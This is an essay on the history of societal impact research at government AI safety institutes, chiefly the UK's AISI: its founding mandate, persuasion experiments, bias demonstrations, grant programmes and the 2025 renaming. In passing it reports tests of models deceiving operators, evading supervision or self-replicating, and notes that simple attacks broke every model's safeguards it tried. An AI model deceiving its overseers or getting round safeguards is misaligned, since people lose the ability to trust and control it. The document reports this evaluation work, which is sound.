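# Societal impact research inside government AI safety institutes

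## What these institutes do and what counts as societal impact research

A government AI safety institute is a public research body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems and advises the government on their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (still AISI) in February 2025. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies.

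The institutes are best known for technical work, such as testing whether a model can find a flaw in software, help someone make a weapon, or evade the people supervising it. Some also do societal impact research, which studies how AI affects the people who use it and the organisations that come to rely on it. How central this research is to the institutes depends largely on what one counts as societal impact and how one measures the research's importance.

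### The institute model

AISI is a research team inside a ministry. It began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister divided that department's functions among other ministries and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

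In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new AI Safety Institute (AISI) three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, academics and the public. AISI would not set regulation, declare any system safe, or be responsible for a decision to release one. It reports its findings to ministers, allied governments and the companies, all of whom are free to ignore them.

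The companies also decide whether AISI can test a frontier model before its release. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and until its release it normally runs only on systems its developer controls. Developers have agreed to let AISI test these models early, but no British law requires them to. The arrangement broke down temporarily in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic was declining to submit a model for the second time in a month.

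Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access was restored after 17 days. On 12 October, a minister confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest models. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee were not reassured. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), their report, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including the lack of a legal power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment.

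Research on people depends less on AI companies' goodwill than testing does, since an experiment on persuasion can use models that are already on sale. It still needs some, because the companies that run chatbots hold the best records of how people use them.

### From what a model can do to what happens: the case of persuasion

The Human Influence team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) studies persuasion, manipulation, deception and emotional attachment. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) explains that the team studies what AI can get people to do, whereas most safety research often focuses on what models can do. Further steps separate an ability from a harm, and each needs its own kind of research.

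Suppose officials want to know whether a model can write a persuasive argument for a change in tax policy. They could begin with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, usually without human participants. The AI Security Institute's work on crime, described in *Our Research Agenda*, shows how this could be done. Institute staff and other government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a large dataset and ran it on a variety of models. A language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A persuasion version would ask for arguments and grade them for evidence, clarity and fit to the audience. Testers can quickly rerun this kind of evaluation on every new model, but the grades don't measure whether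 the arguments change anyone's mind.

Finding out whether talking to the model changes minds requires a human-participant study, an experiment that measures how people's beliefs, feelings or actions change when they use an AI system. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such studies for AISI and the University of Oxford, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on UK policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI system or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. Some of the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral, non-political topic.

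Software randomly assigned participants to their conversation partners. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a gap between their final ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the conversations. The team included a control group because people might change their answers merely because a researcher asked them twice. It also preregistered the experiments, recording its hypotheses and plan of analysis in advance. Without preregistration, researchers can try a dozen comparisons and report the one that came out well, sometimes without realizing it.

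The debaters raised average agreement 8.3 percentage points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The 95% confidence interval for that 4.6-point gap, roughly the range of true differences that would fit the data, is 3.1 to 6.1, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

Percentage points here are steps on the agreement scale, so a gain of 4.6 points does not mean that 4.6% of people switched sides. The same average gain could come from many people each moving a little or from a few moving a long way.

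AI can change people's minds in experiments, but finding out whether anyone is using it that way requires deployment monitoring, which collects evidence on who is using AI, for what, and with what effects. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way conversations with members of the public. The AI Security Institute adds reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit on a larger scale. These reports don't establish what effects such uses have had.

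Several writers doubt that AI persuasion has had much effect outside the laboratory so far. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, concluded that the laboratory results do not carry over to the world. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, concluded that they probably do not, and warned that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. A gap is to be expected, because a campaign first has to get a voter into a quarter-hour conversation, whereas the experiment supplied that conversation.

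Still, the lack of evidence from the field may only show that effects are hard to detect, since covert campaigns try to leave no trace and outsiders rarely see chat logs. For now, it seems safer to conclude that no one has measured an effect in the world than that there is none.

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) acknowledged that it had focused until then on the models themselves, and argued that risk also depends on the systems and infrastructure around them. To limit the harm from persuasion, for example, a developer might train its model to refuse covert political work, a messaging platform might restrict automated accounts, or an election authority might make campaigns disclose their use of AI. AISI cannot order any of these measures, but it can study which ones would work or fund outside researchers to do so. Its Systemic AI Safety Grants drew more than 300 applications, and it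 funded 20 of them with up to £200,000 each, for research on protecting the social systems and critical infrastructure in which organisations are deploying AI.

### Three kinds of societal impact

Persuasion makes a convenient example, but it belongs to only one of three rather different bodies of research that share the label "societal impact".

Research on fairness and rights covers bias, discrimination and privacy. In a typical study, researchers give a model pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and check whether its recommendations differ. The people at risk may never have used the system themselves. For example, an applicant rejected by an employer's software may not know that AI played a part.

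AI's influence on individuals causes harm through their use of it. The AI Security Institute divides this field into open attempts to persuade or deceive, one-sided emotional bonds with a chatbot, and influence too subtle for the user to notice. The boundaries are disputed. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Linch deliberately puts both under one heading, along with relationship-building and the capture of attention. The choice of definition affects how alarming a result looks. A model that changes minds by supplying many accurate facts is a success by some standards, but on Linch's definition it has the same ability as a model that lies well.

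The third kind concerns the resilience of sectors and infrastructure, where a harm may have no single victim and may not arise from any one conversation. AISI set up its Societal Resilience team in 2025 to track how businesses, organisations and individuals use AI, through usage data, interviews, case studies and field observation. The team's list of risks includes markets destabilised by interactions among many AI agents, overreliance on AI, upheaval in the labour market, and essential services that have built AI into their core systems. The older style of testing still matters to this work. According to AISI, a capability evaluation shows how far a model could support a cyberattack, while research on systemic safety examines how well a power grid or a hospital would withstand one.

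In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed bias, privacy, persuasion and trust in institutions as "societal impacts". It listed persuasion again among the abilities that malicious actors might exploit, beside cybercrime and weapons. Influence research therefore counted partly as security research from the start, while research on discrimination did not. AISI's later research agenda has six risk domains, which include human influence and societal resilience but not fairness.

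Much of the disagreement about what happened to societal research arises because people use the term for different topics. Those who mean bias and discrimination are right that AISI dropped the subject, while those who mean persuasion can rightly point to a team that has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants.

### How to tell whether the work is marginal

Four measures help to judge how much weight an institute gives this research, and each has its own way of misleading.

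The easiest evidence to check is the written mandate, which sets out what a government has formally told its institute to do. But a mandate shows only intentions, and a government can put them in a policy paper without acting on them. Official wording can also be months out of date. In October 2026, three months after the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, its home page still described it as a directorate of its old department.

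The AI Security Institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants, but these totals don't show what each team receives. Grant programmes allow a rough comparison. The 20 systemic safety grants cost at most £4 million. The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend, had £27 million and 60 projects by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. That fund includes money from outside partners, so the comparison somewhat overstates the institute's own spending on alignment.

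A count of published papers can misrepresent how much of an institute's work is societal research, even though anyone can check the count. AISI files *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) under Human Influence, but the study examines how models behave, and the people they advised were simulated. A count by team would record it as research on people. Secrecy also skews the count. AISI publishes detailed papers on its persuasion experiments, but in its public research agenda it lists dual-use science, the kind that could help someone make a weapon, as one of six risk domains and withholds the details of that work. Societal research could therefore fill much of the publication list and still be a small share of the staff's work.

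Influence on decisions matters most and is the hardest to observe. AISI aims for it by keeping policymakers informed, turning findings into standards and protocols, and helping developers fix the problems its tests uncover. This process is occasionally visible. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also asked AISI to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Societal research would have a comparable influence if a developer retrained a chatbot because of a study of emotional attachment, or a minister rewrote election rules after reading an experiment on persuasion. Even then, the same decision might have been made without the research.

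## 2023 and 2024: a broad founding mandate and a narrower first programme

On 2 November 2023, UK ministers promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that AISI would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. AISI's first technical results, published six months later, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, autonomous software and the ease of getting around a model's safeguards, but not bias or misinformation.

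Much of the narrowing happened under the same government that had made the promise, before ministers renamed AISI and took bias out of its remit in February 2025.

### The founding remit

AISI took over the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced in April 2023 and which started with £100 million. In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI by developing the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to understand the risks and govern the technology. Sociotechnical work considers the technical and social sides of an issue together. The department's example was bias, since a model can contain and magnify the biases in its training data, and engineering alone is not enough to evaluate them.

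The department expected AISI's early evaluations to cover four areas. The first was dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help a malicious user, for instance in hacking, biology, weapons acquisition or large-scale disinformation. The second was system safety and security, which involved finding out how attackers could break a model's safeguards. The third was loss of control, which involved testing for abilities such as deceiving human operators or self-replication. The fourth was societal impacts, which included biased output and systemic discrimination, harm to privacy, persuasion and manipulation, psychological effects, and effects on democracy and public trust in institutions.

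Societal evaluations would take place partly after a model's release and draw on usage data and incident reports. The department also suggested that AISI might help set up a process for the public to report harms from AI systems, gather data on how people use these systems, and design tests for the "diffuse and hard-to-measure effects of integrating AI into society". Much of what AISI would later call societal resilience research was therefore proposed from the start.

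The department did not firmly commit to any of this, though. It said early evaluations would "likely" cover the four areas, and it gave the research projects as examples of what AISI "may pursue". It also wanted AISI to concentrate on research that universities and industry could not do or were not doing. It argued that only governments can run national security evaluations, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For societal impacts, it named several organisations already working on the subject, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and proposed to build on their work. This gave AISI a reason to assign its own staff to weapons and hacking and rely on others for social harms, regardless of its listed priorities.

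Some people at the founding summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, wanted social harms to get more priority. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a roundtable there on the risks of integrating frontier AI into society. Her summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), described the societal risks of known frontier models as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The word "existential" was pointed, since people in AI safety usually reserve it for human extinction. The roundtable called for technical evaluations that include societal metrics and account for where people use a model. It also wanted evaluations to be continuous and to follow whole workflows instead of relying on fixed sets of questions.

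Another roundtable, on the duties of AI developers, concluded that companies should share data on how people use their systems. The government, as host of the summit, published all these summaries with a note that they were not government policy, so AISI had no obligation to act on them.

### Two research directors in four months

The Taskforce did hire for this part of the remit. On 30 October 2023, three days before it became AISI, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, "an expert in evaluating social harms from frontier models". Computer Weekly reported that she came from Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems, and had previously led Twitter's team for ethics, transparency and accountability in machine learning. In *Frontier AI Taskforce*, the Taskforce's chair, Hogarth (2023), counted 11 partner organisations, but they worked in other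 fields, namely biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour.

By 5 February 2024 Chowdhury had left the post. In his next progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote that AISI and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives", in part so that she could continue to focus on her other projects in the field. "In part" implies that there was another reason, but he did not give one.

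In the same report, Hogarth announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead AISI's work on societal impacts as a research director. Summerfield had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Hogarth said AISI had spent the months since the summit strengthening its team around "a core research and engineering roadmap". He measured the team's progress by its combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168.

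The two appointees came from different traditions. Chowdhury had worked on holding companies accountable for what their algorithms do to people, including people who never chose to use them. Summerfield's field, cognitive neuroscience, studies how individuals perceive, learn and decide, which suits it to experiments on how talking to a chatbot affects a person. AISI's societal research did move in that direction, but the public documents don't show whether Summerfield caused the shift or AISI chose him because it had already decided on it. His appointment and a new definition of societal impacts appeared in the same progress report.

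### Was bias fading before 2025?

The new definition of societal impacts covered the direct impact of advanced AI on individuals and society, including how much interacting with a system affects people and what tasks they use AI for, at work and in private. The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated it four days after Hogarth's report, in a paper on its approach to evaluations. The definition no longer mentioned bias, discrimination, privacy or democracy, all of which the department had listed three months earlier.

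By October 2024 the emphasis had become more psychological. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave as examples how far AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe and beneficial. The societal impacts team had also begun to consider whether AI could enable crime or destabilise society. These are security questions, and "security" was not added to the institute's name until four months later.

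The February 2024 paper includes a whole case study on bias, which AISI took from its demonstrations at Bletchley, although the wording alone suggests that bias had been dropped by then.

In one demonstration, AISI repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators produce stereotypes when a prompt contains a description such as a character trait. AISI ran the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The images were better but still showed stereotypes. For example, the prompt "a poor white person" sometimes still produced mostly non-white faces.

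AISI designed the other demonstration itself, to look for bias with a measurable cost. Its researchers generated profiles of teenagers with different academic interests, hobbies and personalities, then varied the teenagers' sex and their parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played a friend, as models do in some existing apps, and recommended a career based on what it had learned during the friendship. Because careers differ in pay, biased advice could lead to differences in earnings.

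For a teenager interested in French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It recommended becoming a historian 4% of the time for the affluent teenager and 74% of the time for the less affluent one.

An 80-point gap is unlikely to be noise, but it comes from one profile and one unnamed model. AISI presumably picked a striking example for an audience of politicians. It wrote that models could discriminate by sex as well as class, but published figures only for class. It also warned that the purpose of the summit demonstrations "was not to present robust evaluations research". No real teenagers took part, so to know whether such advice costs anyone money, researchers would have to find out how many young people ask a chatbot about careers and how many follow its advice.

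AISI planned to follow up this result by grounding its evaluations in realistic user behaviour, which would have answered the objection about real teenagers. But it proposed a "particular focus" on psychological and epistemic impacts, meaning effects on people's minds and on what they believe. AISI therefore intended to use the method that bias research needed mainly on other subjects.

The later definitions still left room for research on bias. Career advice that depends on the parents' income directly affects an individual and is hardly "safe and beneficial", and neither of AISI's 2024 papers on its evaluation methods ruled the subject out. But the definitions did not name bias, so AISI had to weigh it against the topics they did name. In October AISI explained that it concentrated on critical risks with the greatest potential for harm, on areas where government has special expertise, and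 on work that would not duplicate efforts elsewhere. Bias ranks low on these criteria because its harms are usually spread thinly over many people and universities had been studying it for years.

Bias seems to have been losing priority well before 2025, though it was still a permitted subject. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, so neither change can explain a definition that AISI adopted in February 2024. AISI's criteria for choosing its work are a more plausible cause, perhaps along with the interests of its staff.

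### What AISI tested

The February paper still listed societal impacts as one of four areas AISI would focus on when testing models before release, along with misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

The AI Safety Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* gives the May results for five models that were already on the market, which it identifies only by colour. Most of the models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. The best models solved over half of a set of hacking puzzles meant for high school students but struggled with university-level puzzles. Two models were able to complete 20% to 40% of tasks that would take an expert less than an hour when working as agents, carrying out a series of steps on a computer without supervision, but they completed none of the longer tasks.

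The safeguards did worst. With simple attacks and five attempts, AISI's testers got every model they tried to comply with almost every harmful request.

Towards the end of the paper, AISI wrote that evaluators should also look at how advanced AI affects the people who use it, and that it had research under way. It reported nothing else on societal impacts. This was not very surprising in May, as Summerfield had been in post for about three months and AISI had still been building procedures for ethical oversight and data protection in February. Experiments on people need much more of both than testing a model against a bank of questions does.

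A slow start is a weaker explanation for the lack of a societal domain in the tests that AISI ran jointly with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) at the end of the year. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. Its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December, covered the same areas except safeguards.

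For example, AISI tested both Claude and o1 on 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private. Each model solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level challenges. Claude did better than the best of its comparison models, which solved 29%, while o1 did worse than another model that solved 46%.

AISI does not publish everything, so it could have run societal tests on these models without disclosing them. The handling of biology is weak evidence against this. AISI withheld its biology findings from both reports, but the institutes still listed biology as a domain and told readers that the British results were missing. They included no such note about societal impacts. However, they may have limited the joint exercise to subjects that both institutes worked on.

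The omission also has a practical reason, which is that the institutes had each model for only a limited period before release. In October AISI had described three tiers of testing that it was trying out for such periods. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If the results are worrying, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand. AISI would move to its most intensive methods only after a further alarming result. These can include studies with human participants and can take several weeks. AISI conceded that studies on people are too slow to cover every domain of concern.

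That arrangement works for hacking, where an automated test can detect a risk, but it works poorly for persuasion, because a model's effect on people's beliefs may not show up until people talk to it, and testing with people is the most expensive tier. A body that organises its year around pre-release tests will therefore tend to produce little societal research, even if everyone there thinks it important. This excuses only the lack of research on unreleased models, since AISI could study people's reactions to public models at any time.

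In *Our First Year*, published on AISI's first anniversary, its director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, presented societal work as part of the core programme. They reported that AISI had evaluated 16 models and built suites of tests for hacking, chemical and biological misuse, agents, safeguards and "the impacts on society". But the societal suite had contributed nothing to the May results or the joint reports, so outsiders had little to judge it by.

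Ilott and Leung also gave AISI's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems", and left out the earlier phrase about sociotechnical infrastructure. In February Hogarth had called AISI's first major project "the sociotechnical evaluation of frontier AI systems", although three of the four areas he described concerned what models can do or how well their safeguards hold. AISI was still using the word "sociotechnical" that autumn, but for research it was paying others to do.

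### A survey on chatbots that behave like people

AISI did publish research on people in 2024. In September it released *Should AI systems behave like people?*, which reports a survey on whether the public wants chatbots to seem human. A human manner can make a chatbot easier and more pleasant to use, but it can also help fraudsters impersonate people, and it may leave users open to manipulation if they form a personal bond with the chatbot. AISI wanted the public, not only researchers and policymakers, to have a say in what counts as safe behaviour.

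The polling company Deltapoll put the questions to 1,583 UK adults in March 2024. AISI excluded people who answered "don't know" throughout or could not say whether they had used a chatbot, then weighted the answers of the remaining 1,498 to match the census. To offset people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, AISI wrote two opposite versions of each statement and showed each version to half the sample. For example, one half read that it is OK to be rude to a chatbot because it is just a computer program, and the other half read that it is wrong to be rude to a chatbot even though it is just a computer program.

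Respondents felt most strongly about relationships. 65% opposed people forming relationships with AI, even if this might relieve loneliness, and 17% did not. 69% wanted chatbots to be unable to produce sexually explicit material, against 15%. Half of the women strongly agreed with this.

In addition, 68% of respondents agreed that a customer service chat should make clear whether the agent is human, and 59% worried that it would soon be impossible to tell.

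Respondents objected more to emotional language that could be taken literally. While 61% objected to a chatbot expressing joy or loneliness, 52% saw no problem with one that was "happy to help", which most people presumably hear as a figure of speech. Most respondents (64%) did not want a chatbot to swear or use slang, and 48% were glad that chatbots are rather stiff and formal, compared with 22% who wanted them more relaxed. Respondents were least sure about blame. When Deltapoll asked whether an AI system can behave immorally, 38% chose "neither agree nor disagree" or "don't know", and the sample split about evenly on whether it can take responsibility for its actions.

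The survey looks like a careful record of public opinion at the time, but it dated quickly. Deltapoll asked only about text chatbots, and two months after the fieldwork OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a model that could speak in a laughing, teasing or flirtatious voice. About a third of the sample had never used a chatbot, and those who had were more relaxed about chatbots using phrases such as "I think" or "happy to help". AISI thought that attitudes might change as the technology spread.

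A bigger limitation is that the survey measured attitudes to chatbots, not the effects of using them. Someone may disapprove of friendship with machines in general and still find a chatbot comforting when they feel low. To learn whether human-like behaviour creates attachment, or whether attachment does any harm, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's behaviour and observe the effects on users. AISI later ran experiments of this kind.

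### Paying outsiders to study society

The government made a bigger commitment in May 2024, when Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced grants at a second international summit, in Seoul, in the same week that AISI published its test results. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the programme was "designed to broaden the Institute's remit" to include systemic AI safety. "Restore" might have been more accurate, since the founding document had already included this work.

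*Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), the AI Safety Institute's guide for applicants, contrasted systemic safety, which protects the society around AI, with model safety, which tries to make the models themselves less dangerous. To address fake images, researchers working on model safety might train an image generator to refuse certain requests, whereas one of the government's examples of a systemic project was to intervene on the platforms that spread the images.

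Donelan presented the new programme as the next stage of her plan. Evaluations for models were now in place, she said, and "Phase 2" was to make AI safe across the whole of society. If she was right, societal work was still a priority and had been scheduled to follow the evaluations. The grants are some evidence of this, but in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same week, the AI Safety Institute named agents as the likely next subject for its own evaluation teams.

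Summerfield and Shahar Avin, who was on secondment from a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, were to lead the programme inside AISI. When applications opened on 15 October, Labour was in office and the justification for the programme had shifted somewhat. In the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted to speed up the adoption of AI to help growth and public services, and that this depended on public trust. Research on what could go wrong would help build that trust. This tied the programme to the new government's main economic aim, though a little uncomfortably, since good research on the risks of AI might well reduce public confidence in it.

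The first phase accounted for £4 million of the £8.5 million total. AISI wanted projects that would look two to five years ahead, describe how frontier AI could expose weaknesses in sectors such as health, education, law and the media, and test ways of making those sectors more resilient. It framed the exercise as a search for ideas. The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* lists the aims as gaining a first understanding of the risks in key sectors, building a larger community of researchers, and finding promising remedies to develop later. AISI also hoped to reach groups it had "little awareness" of.

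Two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the competition. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the 300 or so applications to 82. A panel under Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, assessed those, and AISI made the final choice of 20. It announced them in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, under its new name. The winners included:

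- The Alan Turing Institute, to study disinformation made with AI during security incidents and how to reduce the risk of public disorder.
- Queen Mary University of London, to study how workplaces can counter systemic risks from AI.
- The University of Nottingham, to develop ways of investigating AI safety incidents and learning from them.
- Ulster University, to examine the use of AI agents in judicial decisions.
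- The University of Southampton and two partners, to reduce the privacy risk from models that can work out where someone took a photograph.

The list covers privacy, work and public order, so it is much closer to the founding document than AISI's own published tests had been. Judging by their titles, however, six or seven of the 20 projects are mainly about the design or behaviour of AI systems rather than society, such as how agents cooperate in games or how to run a model confidentially. No title mentions bias or discrimination, and AISI did not list them among the programme's themes. Some of the projects may well deal with them, because it would be odd to study AI in the courts without asking whether the system treats people equally.

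AISI expected the projects to produce their findings over the following 12 months. It would count the first phase a success if the projects pointed to promising directions for larger grants and the people involved reached a shared understanding of systemic safety. These were modest measures, which the programme could meet without making any hospital or bank safer. They were reasonable for seed money of up to £200,000 a project, but they left the real test to later work. The government had held back £4.5 million for later phases, and in 2025 AISI also opened a separate Challenge Fund for outside researchers.

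There are good reasons to give this work to outside researchers, so doing so was not necessarily a demotion. In May 2024 AISI had just over 30 technical researchers, and no team of that size could know enough about courtrooms, clinics, telecoms networks and chemical plants. Britain's workplace safety regulator, which won one of the grants, already knows a great deal about dangerous industrial sites. Outside research is also easier for the public to see. Grant holders own their results, but they must make every reasonable effort to share what they learn and must release any software under an open licence, whereas AISI keeps much of its own testing secret.

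The arrangement also has drawbacks. AISI made the final selection, but only from what people proposed, so an important subject would get no money if nobody pitched it well. Grant holders had to attend regular meetings and report to a programme officer, and AISI wanted governments to take up their results quickly. Even so, they were less closely connected to policy than a team that works inside a ministry and tests each new model as it arrives. The funding was also small. The full £8.5 million was less than a tenth of what the government initially put into the Taskforce.

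On balance, the grants seem to have widened what AISI paid attention to, but the change cost little and could be reversed. When a grant runs out, the expertise stays with the university or company that did the work, and the government keeps it only if AISI has its own staff to continue the research.

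## February 2025: the UK institute is renamed and bias leaves its remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Much of the argument that followed was about the statement in the accompanying press release that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

### What ministers announced

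According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on subjects including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services.

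Kyle was not consistent about whether any of this was a change. He promised in the press release that AISI's work "won't change". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he used the present tense, saying that AISI's staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" and are "not politicians – nor should they be." Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". But on the same day Kyle (2025) also told Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons technology committee, in a letter that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". The announcement took work away from AISI only if it had previously worked on bias, in which case somebody else would need to take over.

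Some early readers overestimated how much AISI's remit had shrunk. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that AISI no longer seemed to be working on the danger of AI running out of control. The press release does omit that danger, but Kyle told his Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that AISI was studying how it might happen.

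Meyer also reported that AISI had stopped monitoring societal risks altogether, but ministers had not said this. They ruled out two subjects by name and did not mention emotional attachment or AI's spread through the economy. Kyle promised to protect citizens from people who would use AI "against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and research on political persuasion fits easily within that promise.

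### The objections

Michael Birtwistle, an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society, made the fullest case against the change. Mark Say quotes him at length in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Birtwistle accepted that national security is an essential duty of government and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he argued that people still needed to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. He said the narrower remit risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", which the government had earlier promised to tackle through AISI. He could not tell whether ministers had another plan for tackling them.

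He also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, which treats bias, discrimination and privacy violations as well-established harms. Kyle cited the same report that month for its warning that models might become dangerous even when no one misuses them.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle also pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Ministers had reason to worry about a backlash even if they cared little about fairness research, because they wanted companies and public services to adopt AI quickly.

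Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a 'downgrade' of ethics standards*. He argued that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that a government that ignores what data goes into AI models leaves those choices to the largest internet platforms. His point about data is only partly an objection to the renaming, because AISI had no power over training data under its old name either.

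Khlaaf (2025), in *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, focused more on the partnership with the defence laboratory than on bias. She feared that superficial checks made "under the banner of security" would clear military AI for use before it was ready, and she wanted evaluators to be free from the influence of industry partnerships. AISI would have struggled to meet that standard at any time, since it tests unreleased models only with their developers' agreement.

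The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised the problem of malfunction. An AI system that runs a power grid or a financial market can fail with no attacker involved, and looking only at misuse would miss such failures. Kyle's remarks on loss of control partly address this problem, but they barely cover ordinary unreliability.

Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more relaxed. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in a statement MacKenzie published for the group in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

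Nine months later, Rachovitsa (2025), who teaches human rights law at the University of Nottingham, examined AISI's public materials in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She found that AISI had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience", a term she called "obscure", and had dropped references to unequal outcomes, harm to individual welfare and public accountability. She concluded that AISI now dealt only with security risks and that its new research agenda left little room for work on resilience or human influence.

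The second conclusion is too strong, because that agenda lists both subjects as risk domains in their own right. Her evidence on unequal outcomes is stronger. "Resilience" came to cover some of what "societal impacts" had covered, but no new term covered whether AI systems treat some people worse than others.

### Had the focus always been security?

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". A spokesperson for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) went further and told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

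This is a mostly accurate account of what AISI had tested, judging by its published results. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, who criticised the renaming, also said in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that AISI's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". She thought that focus was the problem, and wanted ministers to turn AISI into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

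This misstates what the government had asked AISI to do, because the founding document and the promises made at the launch both included bias. Meyer adds that AISI had invited grant applications on how AI could reinforce social biases in transport or emergency services.

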